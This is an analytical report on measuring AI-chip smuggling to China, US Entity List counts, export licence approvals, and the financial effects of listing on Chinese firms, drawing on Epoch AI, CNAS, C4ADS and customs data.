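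Mirror statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but some of these have effects too small to explain the gap here. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries leave them out. A 10% margin would raise $0.6 billion only to $0.66 billion, and freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to explain the gap. Shipping delays also explain little. China imported an average of about $0.16 billion of these servers a month, and any that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in 2024 would be partly offset by servers still in transit at the end of 2025.

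Goods in transit are a more plausible explanation for the gap, because countries normally exclude from their export statistics goods that only change planes or ships on their territory. Malaysia does count re-exports, which made up 22% of its exports in November 2025 (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2025). The $0.6 billion should therefore include servers that cleared Malaysian customs before going on to China, but not those that stayed in transit. Transit alone should not create the gap, though, because importing countries generally record where a product was made. China should list a server built in Taiwan as Taiwanese, whatever route it took.

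The same convention creates a more serious problem when the server was made in Malaysia. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. Both records are correct, but the mirror statistics show a gap. The sale to China may also have been legal. China bought nearly $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. If less than a fifth of that value had arrived through Hong Kong in Malaysian-made servers, it would account for the whole $3.2 billion. Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by country of origin, so researchers can check how much of this trade took place.

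A gap could also appear if Malaysian exporters reported goods as computer parts and Chinese importers reported the same goods as servers. Comparing the two categories together would reveal this. But some mismatches are deliberate. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seizure of servers that were listed as electric components in the paperwork.

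Freight and timing can therefore account for perhaps $0.2 billion, while origin and classification could account for much more. The supply of servers was large enough for smuggling to explain the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025 alone. That is more than half the size of the gap, although the category includes laptops and Malaysia was building many data centres of its own. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure how many chips were smuggled. It is not an upper limit either, because it excludes any diverted server that Chinese customs correctly recorded as Taiwanese.

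### Adding up known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) begins with a list of alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. It converts the chips in each case into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The older A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and the newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

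The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them supply almost 90% of the total:

| Case | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press reports |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | Singapore fraud charges |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Seven smaller cases | About 11,000 | Mostly press reports and criminal cases |

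US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. The only figure the indictment gives for servers reaching China is $510 million, in April and May 2025. At the same price per chip, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the entry in the table. The indictment also alleges that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.

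The estimate for Megaspeed is the number of Nvidia chips it imported minus the number found at its data centres. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, and that Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 are unaccounted for, which is weaker evidence of diversion than a record of their arrival in China. Some might have been in storage. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that a US official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Epoch AI therefore allows that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

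The Singapore cases could end in convictions for lying to suppliers without establishing where the chips went. The accused allegedly told suppliers that Singapore firms would be the final users of the equipment. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Singapore prosecutes fraud of this kind but does not enforce other countries' export controls.

The plea deal in the Hao Global case is much firmer evidence, but it covers only 0.6% of Epoch AI's total. Almost everything else in that total is still an allegation, although prosecutors usually have better access to company records than journalists do.

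### How the detection rate drives the total

Epoch AI next reduces the 282,000 to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. In simplified form,

total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled computing power that appears in the list of cases. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of it, the true total is four times what they found.

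The middle of Epoch AI's range for Supermicro is 75% of the alleged chips, and for Megaspeed 50%. Applying these leaves about 106,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents, and the remaining cases add about 30,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate overall, which brings the sum of 191,000 down to about 153,000. The result then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 reached China | Total if 153,000 did |
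|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI repeats this calculation many times in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range. The median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is very close to the last column of the table, so nearly all of the uncertainty could come from the detection rate alone.

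Epoch AI gives two ranges for that rate. The main text has 10–80% with a median of 25%, and a note has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the range in the note. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions elsewhere, and the median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range. That gives 24.5% for 10–60%, which matches the note, but 28.3% for 10–80%. The choice of range has little effect on the upper end of the estimate, which depends much more on dividing by low rates such as 10% or 25% than by high ones such as 60% or 80%.

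No direct evidence supports either range. Epoch AI borrowed estimated detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that these are better guides than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the borrowed rates are uncertain too, since investigators can't know how much tax evasion they have missed.

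A single detection rate also assumes that investigators are as likely to find a small scheme as a large one. Suppose they have found every scheme as large as the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, but only a quarter of the smaller trade. After the same discounts, the two large cases contribute 129,000 H100-equivalents and the smaller ones 96,000, for a total of 225,000. That is less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate from the same cases. The true figure could also be much higher if an operation as large as Supermicro's remains undiscovered.

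### Estimates from the resale market

Epoch AI makes a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found a similar number of sellers a month later. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

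The middle values of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the total to 144,000. The full model produces higher numbers because a few very large sellers raise the average. Its median for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

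Sales per seller are the weakest part of this calculation, since the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. Reporters got their volume figures mostly from sellers, who had a reason to exaggerate their stock to attract customers. Some sellers may also have offered the same chips, or sold them to each other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had similar problems when it searched three Chinese online marketplaces. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts 132 listings for controlled chips in December 2024, with a total implied stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warns that the figures are probably unreliable.

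Many reports give a deal's value without the number of chips, so the estimates also depend on the price per chip. One broker in the CNAS report arranged 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each including the servers. Several of Epoch AI's cases imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per chip. In another deal, the resale price was only about 28% above the manufacturer's. A report of $1 billion in sales could therefore mean 40,000 H100s at $25,000 or 20,000 at $50,000.

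The Financial Times reported that $1 billion of Nvidia AI chips were sold in China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 (Engadget, *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming just over half were B200s. At that pace, a year's sales would be around 176,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for 2025. The newspaper probably did not find every sale, but its figure supports the lower half of Epoch AI's range more than the upper half.

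High resale prices could also show how well the controls work, because buyers pay extra only when they can't easily get chips at the normal price. The evidence for 2024 is mixed. Some buyers paid double the normal price, but CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article that found Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Rental prices depend on how many data centres compete for customers, and Chinese companies and local governments had built many. Chips were also scarce worldwide, so part of the resale premium might have existed without the controls.

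### Why the combined estimate looks more precise

Epoch AI averages the results from the cases and the resale market, giving more weight to the cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the case-based figure of 530,000, even though the cases have more weight. Both methods sometimes produce very high totals, which raise the average in those runs. Averaging also narrows the range, because the combined result can be very low only if both methods produce low totals in the same run, which is uncommon when the draws are independent.

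This narrowing is justified only if the two methods have different errors. But five of the cases appear on both sides of the model, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be those in the Supermicro indictment. Both methods also rely on journalists' judgement about the size of the trade. Either method alone gives a 5% chance that the total is below about 200,000, which is a safer lower limit than 290,000.

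Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Its alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that China had around 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. The smuggled share would be 19% at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end. Epoch AI added the smuggled chips to its public chip ownership dataset on 30 April 2026, so comparisons of its China figures from before and after that date need to account for the change.

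Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch AI with a much larger estimate of about two million advanced chips entering China through such schemes in 2024 and 2025. The April report does not support this figure, since its median estimate is 466,000 chips and the top of its 90% interval is 1.09 million.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

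Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates, from CNAS for 2024 and from Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, for 2025. The table gives the medians:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
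| Both years, H100-equivalents | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The yearly figures do not add up exactly to the two-year totals, because the median of a sum is not usually the sum of the medians.)

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, CNAS assumes that about two-thirds of the smuggled chips were H100s or similar and the rest were A100s, while Epoch AI puts the share of H100s or similar at 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does. With ChinaTalk's mix, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate would fall from 480,000 to about 404,000.

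All three medians for the period are in the hundreds of thousands, but the estimates share data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers from CNAS, along with most of its assumptions about how much each sells. Epoch AI's table of cases also includes the $120 million and $103 million orders in the CNAS report, and its entries for Aperia and Li Ming add up to $390 million, the value of the Singapore case in the CNAS report. If the early press reports exaggerated the trade, all three estimates would be too high.

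The CNAS estimate is also less certain than its median suggests. Its model multiplies assumed numbers of buyers by assumed order sizes, and CNAS says the total for 2024 could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Epoch AI does use evidence that came to light after CNAS published its estimate, mainly the Supermicro indictment and the missing Megaspeed chips. This evidence fits the CNAS estimate fairly well.

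The Malaysian trade gap is a more independent check because it comes from customs records rather than from these cases. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 64,000 H100s at the resale price of $50,000, or 128,000 at the manufacturer's price of $25,000. With the mix of chips in the Supermicro case, which cost less per unit of computing power, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia is only one route, so these amounts are compatible with a total in the hundreds of thousands, but they fit a total of 200,000 just as well as one of 660,000.

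### What individual shipment records show

Researchers who count only documented shipments get far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 270 H100s at $50,000 each or 540 at $25,000 each. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS also found that universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million.

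At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would be worth $16.5 billion, more than a thousand times the value of the shipments that C4ADS found. The two figures are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records. Smugglers have good reason to leave out the chip's name, and honest shippers may list a server under its manufacturer's model number. Shipment-level data are also public for only some countries, and C4ADS did not try to estimate what it had missed.

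If Epoch AI is right, C4ADS's trade data contain less than 0.1% of the smuggled value. Coverage that low can't show whether the total is 100,000 chips or a million. It also can't reliably show whether smuggling is rising or falling, because a single large buyer changes the result. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. If C4ADS's $13.4 million total includes all of that, that day accounts for 65% of the trade recorded over three years.

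Even the $13.4 million minimum is somewhat uncertain. Some records lack a weight or freight cost, or give suspiciously round values. Vietnam has factories that test chips, so a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam may have an ordinary purpose. The Indian government has not confirmed any case of AI chips going through India to China. C4ADS inferred diversion from the pattern of shipments, and no court has ruled on them.

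Serial numbers give the best evidence of where a particular machine ended up. In November 2026, Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a system with 72 Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, the manufacturer, matched the numbers to equipment it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in Chinese financing records, much of it listed at the same data centre. The financing records cover far more equipment, but a borrower's list of collateral is weaker evidence that each machine is there.

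Seizures are also documented, but they cover chips that did not get through. According to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, Malaysian officials linked at least five cases to one network, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit, or about $25 million. More seizures could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. Epoch AI excludes failed attempts from its total.

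### Allegations since April 2026

Later reports give much larger figures than Epoch AI's table. The Information alleged in November 2026 that a network of companies including Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China since 2023. Reuters could not verify this. In a separate indictment in October, US prosecutors accused the owner of the computer supplier Earthmade Computer of conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers.

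Adding these figures to Epoch AI's 282,000 would count some chips twice, because Epoch's table already includes 50,000 from Megaspeed. Replacing that entry with The Information's 240,000 chips, most of them H100s and H200s, would raise the alleged total to about 411,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25%, and with no discount for false allegations, the smuggled total would be 1.6 million. But new cases are also evidence that the detection rate has risen. If the true total were 660,000 all along, the new allegations would mean that journalists and investigators had now found 62% of it. An analyst who adds new cases but keeps the rate at 25% will raise the estimated total by four chips for every newly alleged chip.

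The Information's $7.5 billion total is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's count. According to Mint, the total includes $4.6 billion of chips that Megaspeed imported, the same amount Bloomberg reported for the company's 136,000 chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of those in data centres outside China. Either Nvidia's count is wrong, or the total includes chips that never went to China. The second is plausible because The Information also describes Chinese customers remotely using chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

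Contract values can mislead in the same way. Reuters examined 110 internal Megaspeed approvals and found contracts worth $13.3 billion for restricted Nvidia hardware, some involving a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that the documents do not show that any of the hardware reached China, or who used the computing power.

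## Counts of restricted entities and export licences

BIS publishes the name of every organisation on the Entity List, so counting them takes less guesswork than estimating smuggled chips. Researchers' totals for China still range from 425 to more than 1,300 because they count different things. Licence records, which Congress has occasionally released, give exact numbers of chips but mostly cover approvals, not deliveries.

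### Entries, entities and companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) arranges the Entity List by country, and an organisation with addresses in several countries gets an entry in each. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Entity List Export Restrictions Modified* describes a rule that added two organisations under seven entries, in countries including Canada and Malaysia. BIS also lists addresses without a company name when many suspicious companies share the premises. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added 40 entities under 42 entries, plus four addresses. A news report could accurately give the number of additions as 40, 44 or 46.

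Many entries also include aliases, such as translated or abbreviated names. PRIA's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade* describes a November 2025 rule that removed one company and six aliases. An analyst counting names rather than companies would record seven removals instead of one.

These choices make a large difference to the totals for China, as Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, make clear. They collected Chinese names by hand from three BIS lists:

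| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Chinese entries, including aliases | 1,120 |
| Separate entities | 732 |
| Companies | 497 |
| Universities and other institutions | 235 |
| Entities on the Entity List | 425 |
| Entities on the Unverified List | 253 |
| Entities on the Military End User List | 58 |

The three lists add up to 736, four more than the number of separate entities, because a few organisations appeared on more than one.

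The lists also differ in how tightly they restrict exports. Exporters need a licence to send most controlled goods to an organisation on the Entity List, and to send certain goods to one on the Military End User List. The Unverified List is for organisations whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to confirm. It adds paperwork but no general licence requirement. An organisation can leave that list once BIS completes a check, and if BIS can't do so within 60 days, it starts moving the organisation to the Entity List. About a third of the 732 "restricted" entities were on the Unverified List, the weakest of the three. When BIS moves one of them to the Entity List, the restrictions on it become much tighter, but the combined total stays the same.

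Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, count more than 1,300 Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2013, three times the New York Fed figure. All three work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Part of the difference arises because the New York Fed data end around 2023, before the 140 additions of December 2024. Some of the rest may come from counting universities and institutes as firms. If these made up a third of MITRE's total, as they did in the count of 732, the number of companies would be about 880.

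### The total in December 2026

A total from late 2025 is still nearly right, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then made no additions to the Entity List for more than a year. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries in October 2025, 19 of them in China. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, the next additions were Megaspeed and the six other Southeast Asian firms in November 2026. MITRE's "more than 1,300" therefore remains a reasonable figure for Chinese additions, though fewer are on the list today because some organisations have since been removed.

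One of the seven new entities is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. A count by country lists it under Singapore, so the total for China excludes it even though its parent is Chinese.

The number of AI or chip companies on the list is harder to establish. An entry gives an organisation's names, addresses and licence terms, but not its industry. BIS has also listed Chinese organisations for different reasons. It listed Huawei for violating US sanctions on Iran, and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua amid accusations that it had stolen technology from the American company Micron. In 2020 it listed companies that had helped to build artificial islands in the South China Sea. An analyst has to research each organisation to decide whether to count it. Analysts will reasonably disagree about universities and about firms like Huawei, which makes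 phones and network equipment as well as AI chips.

### How coverage changes without new listings

Before September 2025, an unlisted subsidiary could generally buy American goods even if its parent was listed. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some companies got around the lists by forming unlisted affiliates. The affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, was meant to stop this.

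The rule adds stakes together, so a company is covered if one listed party owns 30% of it and another owns 20%, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. It also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, both A and B are covered, although the listed company's indirect share of B is only 30% (60% × 50%). But a company in which listed parties own 49% is not automatically covered, even if they control its board.

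The Wire China's figure of more than 20,000 affected companies is almost 700 times the 29 entries that BIS added to the list the following week. A chart of the list's length would show a small rise in October 2025, but almost no change when the rule took effect in September or when BIS suspended it in November.

As of December 2026, the rule is suspended. On 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it, and the rule is now set to return on 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the new date to the US–China trade truce, in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Whether thousands of companies are restricted may therefore depend more on trade negotiations than on the companies' own conduct. If the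 rule returns, the government's public screening database will no longer list every entity the rule covers, so exporters and researchers will need ownership records to identify the rest.

BIS can also widen coverage without adding names to the Entity List, by changing how it enforces an existing rule. In May 2026 it published guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips sent to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips went to their offices or data centres abroad. According to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, the US government had left this route open for a year, and one person in the chip industry estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been shipped that way.

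A count of listed entities also ignores how large each company is and how strictly it is restricted. Exporters to SMIC need a licence, but BIS presumes denial only for items uniquely required to make the most advanced chips, at 10 nanometres or below. For Megaspeed, BIS presumes denial for all items.

### Late listings and replacement companies

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed long before BIS listed it. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives the sequence from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

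| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US authorities open an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List |

Megaspeed had imported the 136,000 Nvidia chips in Bloomberg's count at least a year before the listing. The delay also makes it harder to measure effects using listing dates. Nvidia's direct sales to Megaspeed should have stopped in June 2025, so a comparison of sales before and after November 2026 would find almost no change and could wrongly suggest that restricting the company had no effect.

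The reason for the delay is disputed. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department held up the listing for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Justice Department had taken over the criminal investigation, which may also have given officials a reason to wait. Republican senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News.

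The seven listings cover two corporate groups. Apex belongs to Alibaba, and the other six are Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata and related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If the affiliates rule had been in force, BIS might have covered the whole Megaspeed group by listing Swiftdata alone, provided Swiftdata owned at least half of each company. The number of listings would then have risen by two instead of seven, with much the same effect.

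A listing also does not mean that anyone has proved wrongdoing. The Star's *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

Replacement companies also distort the count. If BIS lists a trading company, its owner opens three replacements, and BIS lists those a year later, the total rises from one to four while chip shipments continue. Nobody knows how common this is. Albertson and colleagues say their data do not let them systematically observe whether listed firms create related companies as a workaround.

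A period without listings is just as hard to interpret. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July 2026 that Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had criticised Commerce for adding no Chinese companies since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS probably had not run out of candidates, because US prosecutors kept bringing smuggling cases during those months. The gap overlapped with the trade truce, and the government may have held back to protect the truce.

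### From licence application to use

An exporter that wants to sell a restricted chip applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS sends the application to the State, Energy and Defense departments. They have 30 days to respond, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*, and the president makes the final decision. BIS may approve the sale, deny it or return the application without a decision, often because the application lacks information or the exporter has withdrawn it. An approved exporter may ship up to the permitted quantity, usually within four years. The buyer then installs the chips or, in breach of the licence, passes them to someone else.

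The whole process can take much longer than 30 days. Nvidia says the review and licensing of its recent sales took more than half a year, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

The US approved 879,000 (26%) of the 3.4 million AI chips that chip companies had asked to ship to China over six months, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data released in November 2026 and reported in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, a similar chip. Some applications for the other 74% may still have been under review rather than refused.

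The approval rate varied widely between buyers. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all the chips they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested. According to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips to Tencent and a similar number to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and AMD could sell 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi. Because the same number recurs, BIS probably capped what each supplier could sell to each buyer.

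Such a cap gives buyers a reason to apply through both suppliers. Tencent's 150,000 chips consist of about 75,000 from Nvidia and a similar number that AMD could sell to a Tencent subsidiary. A buyer that needs only 75,000 chips can get both approvals, compare prices and use only one. The total of 879,000 may therefore count some demand twice.

Deliveries were far smaller than approvals. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that "very few" had been shipped (South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*). Much of the early delay occurred because Chinese authorities did not allow purchases until months after the first American approvals. Nvidia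 then recorded $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that is 96,000 chips, or about 11% of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those already licensed.

Much of the criticism in Congress concerned a different list. The Pentagon lists companies that it says assist China's military, and 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, were for four companies now on that list. Being on it does not in itself mean that an exporter needs a licence. Eastland and Ford also point out that only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon briefly listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew the listing, and added them again in June. Counting only Tencent's chips reduces the total to 150,000, or 17%.

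### Approval rates and licence values

Congress has released licence data before. Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC* gives the results of applications to supply those two companies between November 2020 and April 2021, and Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) covers sales to Chinese companies on the Entity List in early 2022:

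| | Huawei, 2020–21 | SMIC, 2020–21 | Listed Chinese companies, January–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 | 242 |
| Approved | 113 | 188 | 192 |
| Returned without action | 48 | 17 | 31 |
| Denied | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Approved, as a share of all applications | 67% | 91% | 79% |
| Approved, as a share of approvals and denials | 98% | 99% | 91% |

The approval rate for Huawei's suppliers could be 67% or 98%, depending on whether returned applications count as refusals. Some returned applications are effectively refusals, because an exporter may withdraw an application after learning that BIS is likely to deny it. Mondaq gives a third figure, 69%, which seems to leave out six applications with no recorded result.

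BIS can have a high approval rate without being lenient, because exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed. In an invented example, ten exporters apply under a presumption of denial and eight succeed, a rate of 80%. BIS then switches to case-by-case review, and 55 of 110 applicants succeed. The approval rate has fallen to 50%, although BIS is approving almost seven times as many sales.

The rate also doesn't distinguish between types of goods. For Huawei, 80 of the 113 approvals were for ordinary goods that needed a licence only because of who was buying them, and for SMIC the figure was 121 of 188. In early 2022, by contrast, 115 of the 192 approved licences included controlled technology. BIS described those sales as mainly low-technology items, which can be consistent with the count because some controlled items are fairly basic.

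The dollar values are even less reliable as a guide to trade. The licences granted for Huawei and SMIC in less than six months were worth about $103 billion, but Deseatnicov and colleagues put all US exports to China under a BIS licence in 2022 at only $1.1 billion. Some of the gap arises because US export statistics leave out licensed goods shipped from factories in other countries. The licences were also valid for years, and their value is the most that an exporter may sell. Commerce said companies use only about half of all licences, according to Reuters' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*.

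In Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, BIS objected that approved licences alone do not show what Huawei and SMIC received or whether the licensing policy works. The agency was right about the data, though it was defending itself against criticism. It could settle much of the argument by publishing the quantity shipped under each licence.

Licence totals may soon become harder to compare over time. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a foreign manufacturer makes advanced chips for the Chinese company that designed them. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a report that Samsung and TSMC have halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences. If BIS grants them, the number of approvals will rise, even though the manufacturers are only resuming sales they used to make without a licence.

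## The accounts and research output of restricted Chinese firms

BIS puts companies on the Entity List to cut them off from American technology, but the list does not show how much they then lose. Researchers look for the damage in company accounts and in measures of research, such as R&D spending and patents. The accounts suggest that listed firms shrink considerably. Some studies find that the firms' research falls, while others find that it rises or stays the same.

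### How much listed firms shrink

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE did the broadest study of the accounts. They took annual accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a Moody's database that covers private and publicly traded companies. Their sample has 149 listed firms, which averaged about ¥700 million (roughly $100 million) in revenue and 637 employees before listing.

BIS listed these firms in different years, which complicates a difference-in-differences comparison. A simple version would use firms listed in 2018 as a comparison for firms listed in 2020, although the 2018 firms might still be shrinking. The MITRE study uses a method that the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna developed for this problem, which compares newly listed firms only with firms not yet on the list and gives more weight to those that resembled the listed firms beforehand. It measures changes from the year before the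 listing. The table gives the average effects over the five years after listing:

| Measure | Change after listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Current liabilities | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit, solvency ratio and current ratio | No significant change |

The solvency ratio is the share of a firm's assets not financed by debt, and the current ratio compares its short-term assets with its short-term debts. Revenue fell more than employment, so listed firms had more staff per yuan of sales. Albertson and colleagues infer that managers ran down their cash first and put off dismissing workers or selling factories.

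The percentages may be too high, because they come from equations in logarithms and the paper does not explain how the results were converted. If the 58% is simply a coefficient of −0.58, revenue actually fell by 1 − e^−0.58, or 44%. By the same conversion, assets fell by 30% and employment by 28%, so the losses would still be large.

The losses also seem to grow over time. Revenue is 35% lower one year after listing and 82% lower after five years, while employment is 17% lower after one year and 64% lower after five. But only firms that BIS listed before 2020 have five years of accounts after listing, so the one-year and five-year estimates cover different groups of firms. If the earliest targets immediately lost 80% of their revenue and later ones lost 20%, the average loss would grow over time even though no individual firm's loss did.

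The large fall in sales is surprising because the controls restrict what a firm can buy. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products may get worse without American components, that customers may avoid a listed supplier, or that the firm may be unable to fill its orders. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a firm that customers avoid may still have all the technology it had before.

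For results by industry, the researchers paired each listed firm with an unlisted one from the same industry, chosen at random but with higher odds for firms with similar revenue, assets and profit. They repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. The bands around these estimates show how much the estimates vary with the choice of partner. The bands are not confidence intervals, and they leave out the uncertainty from having few listed firms.

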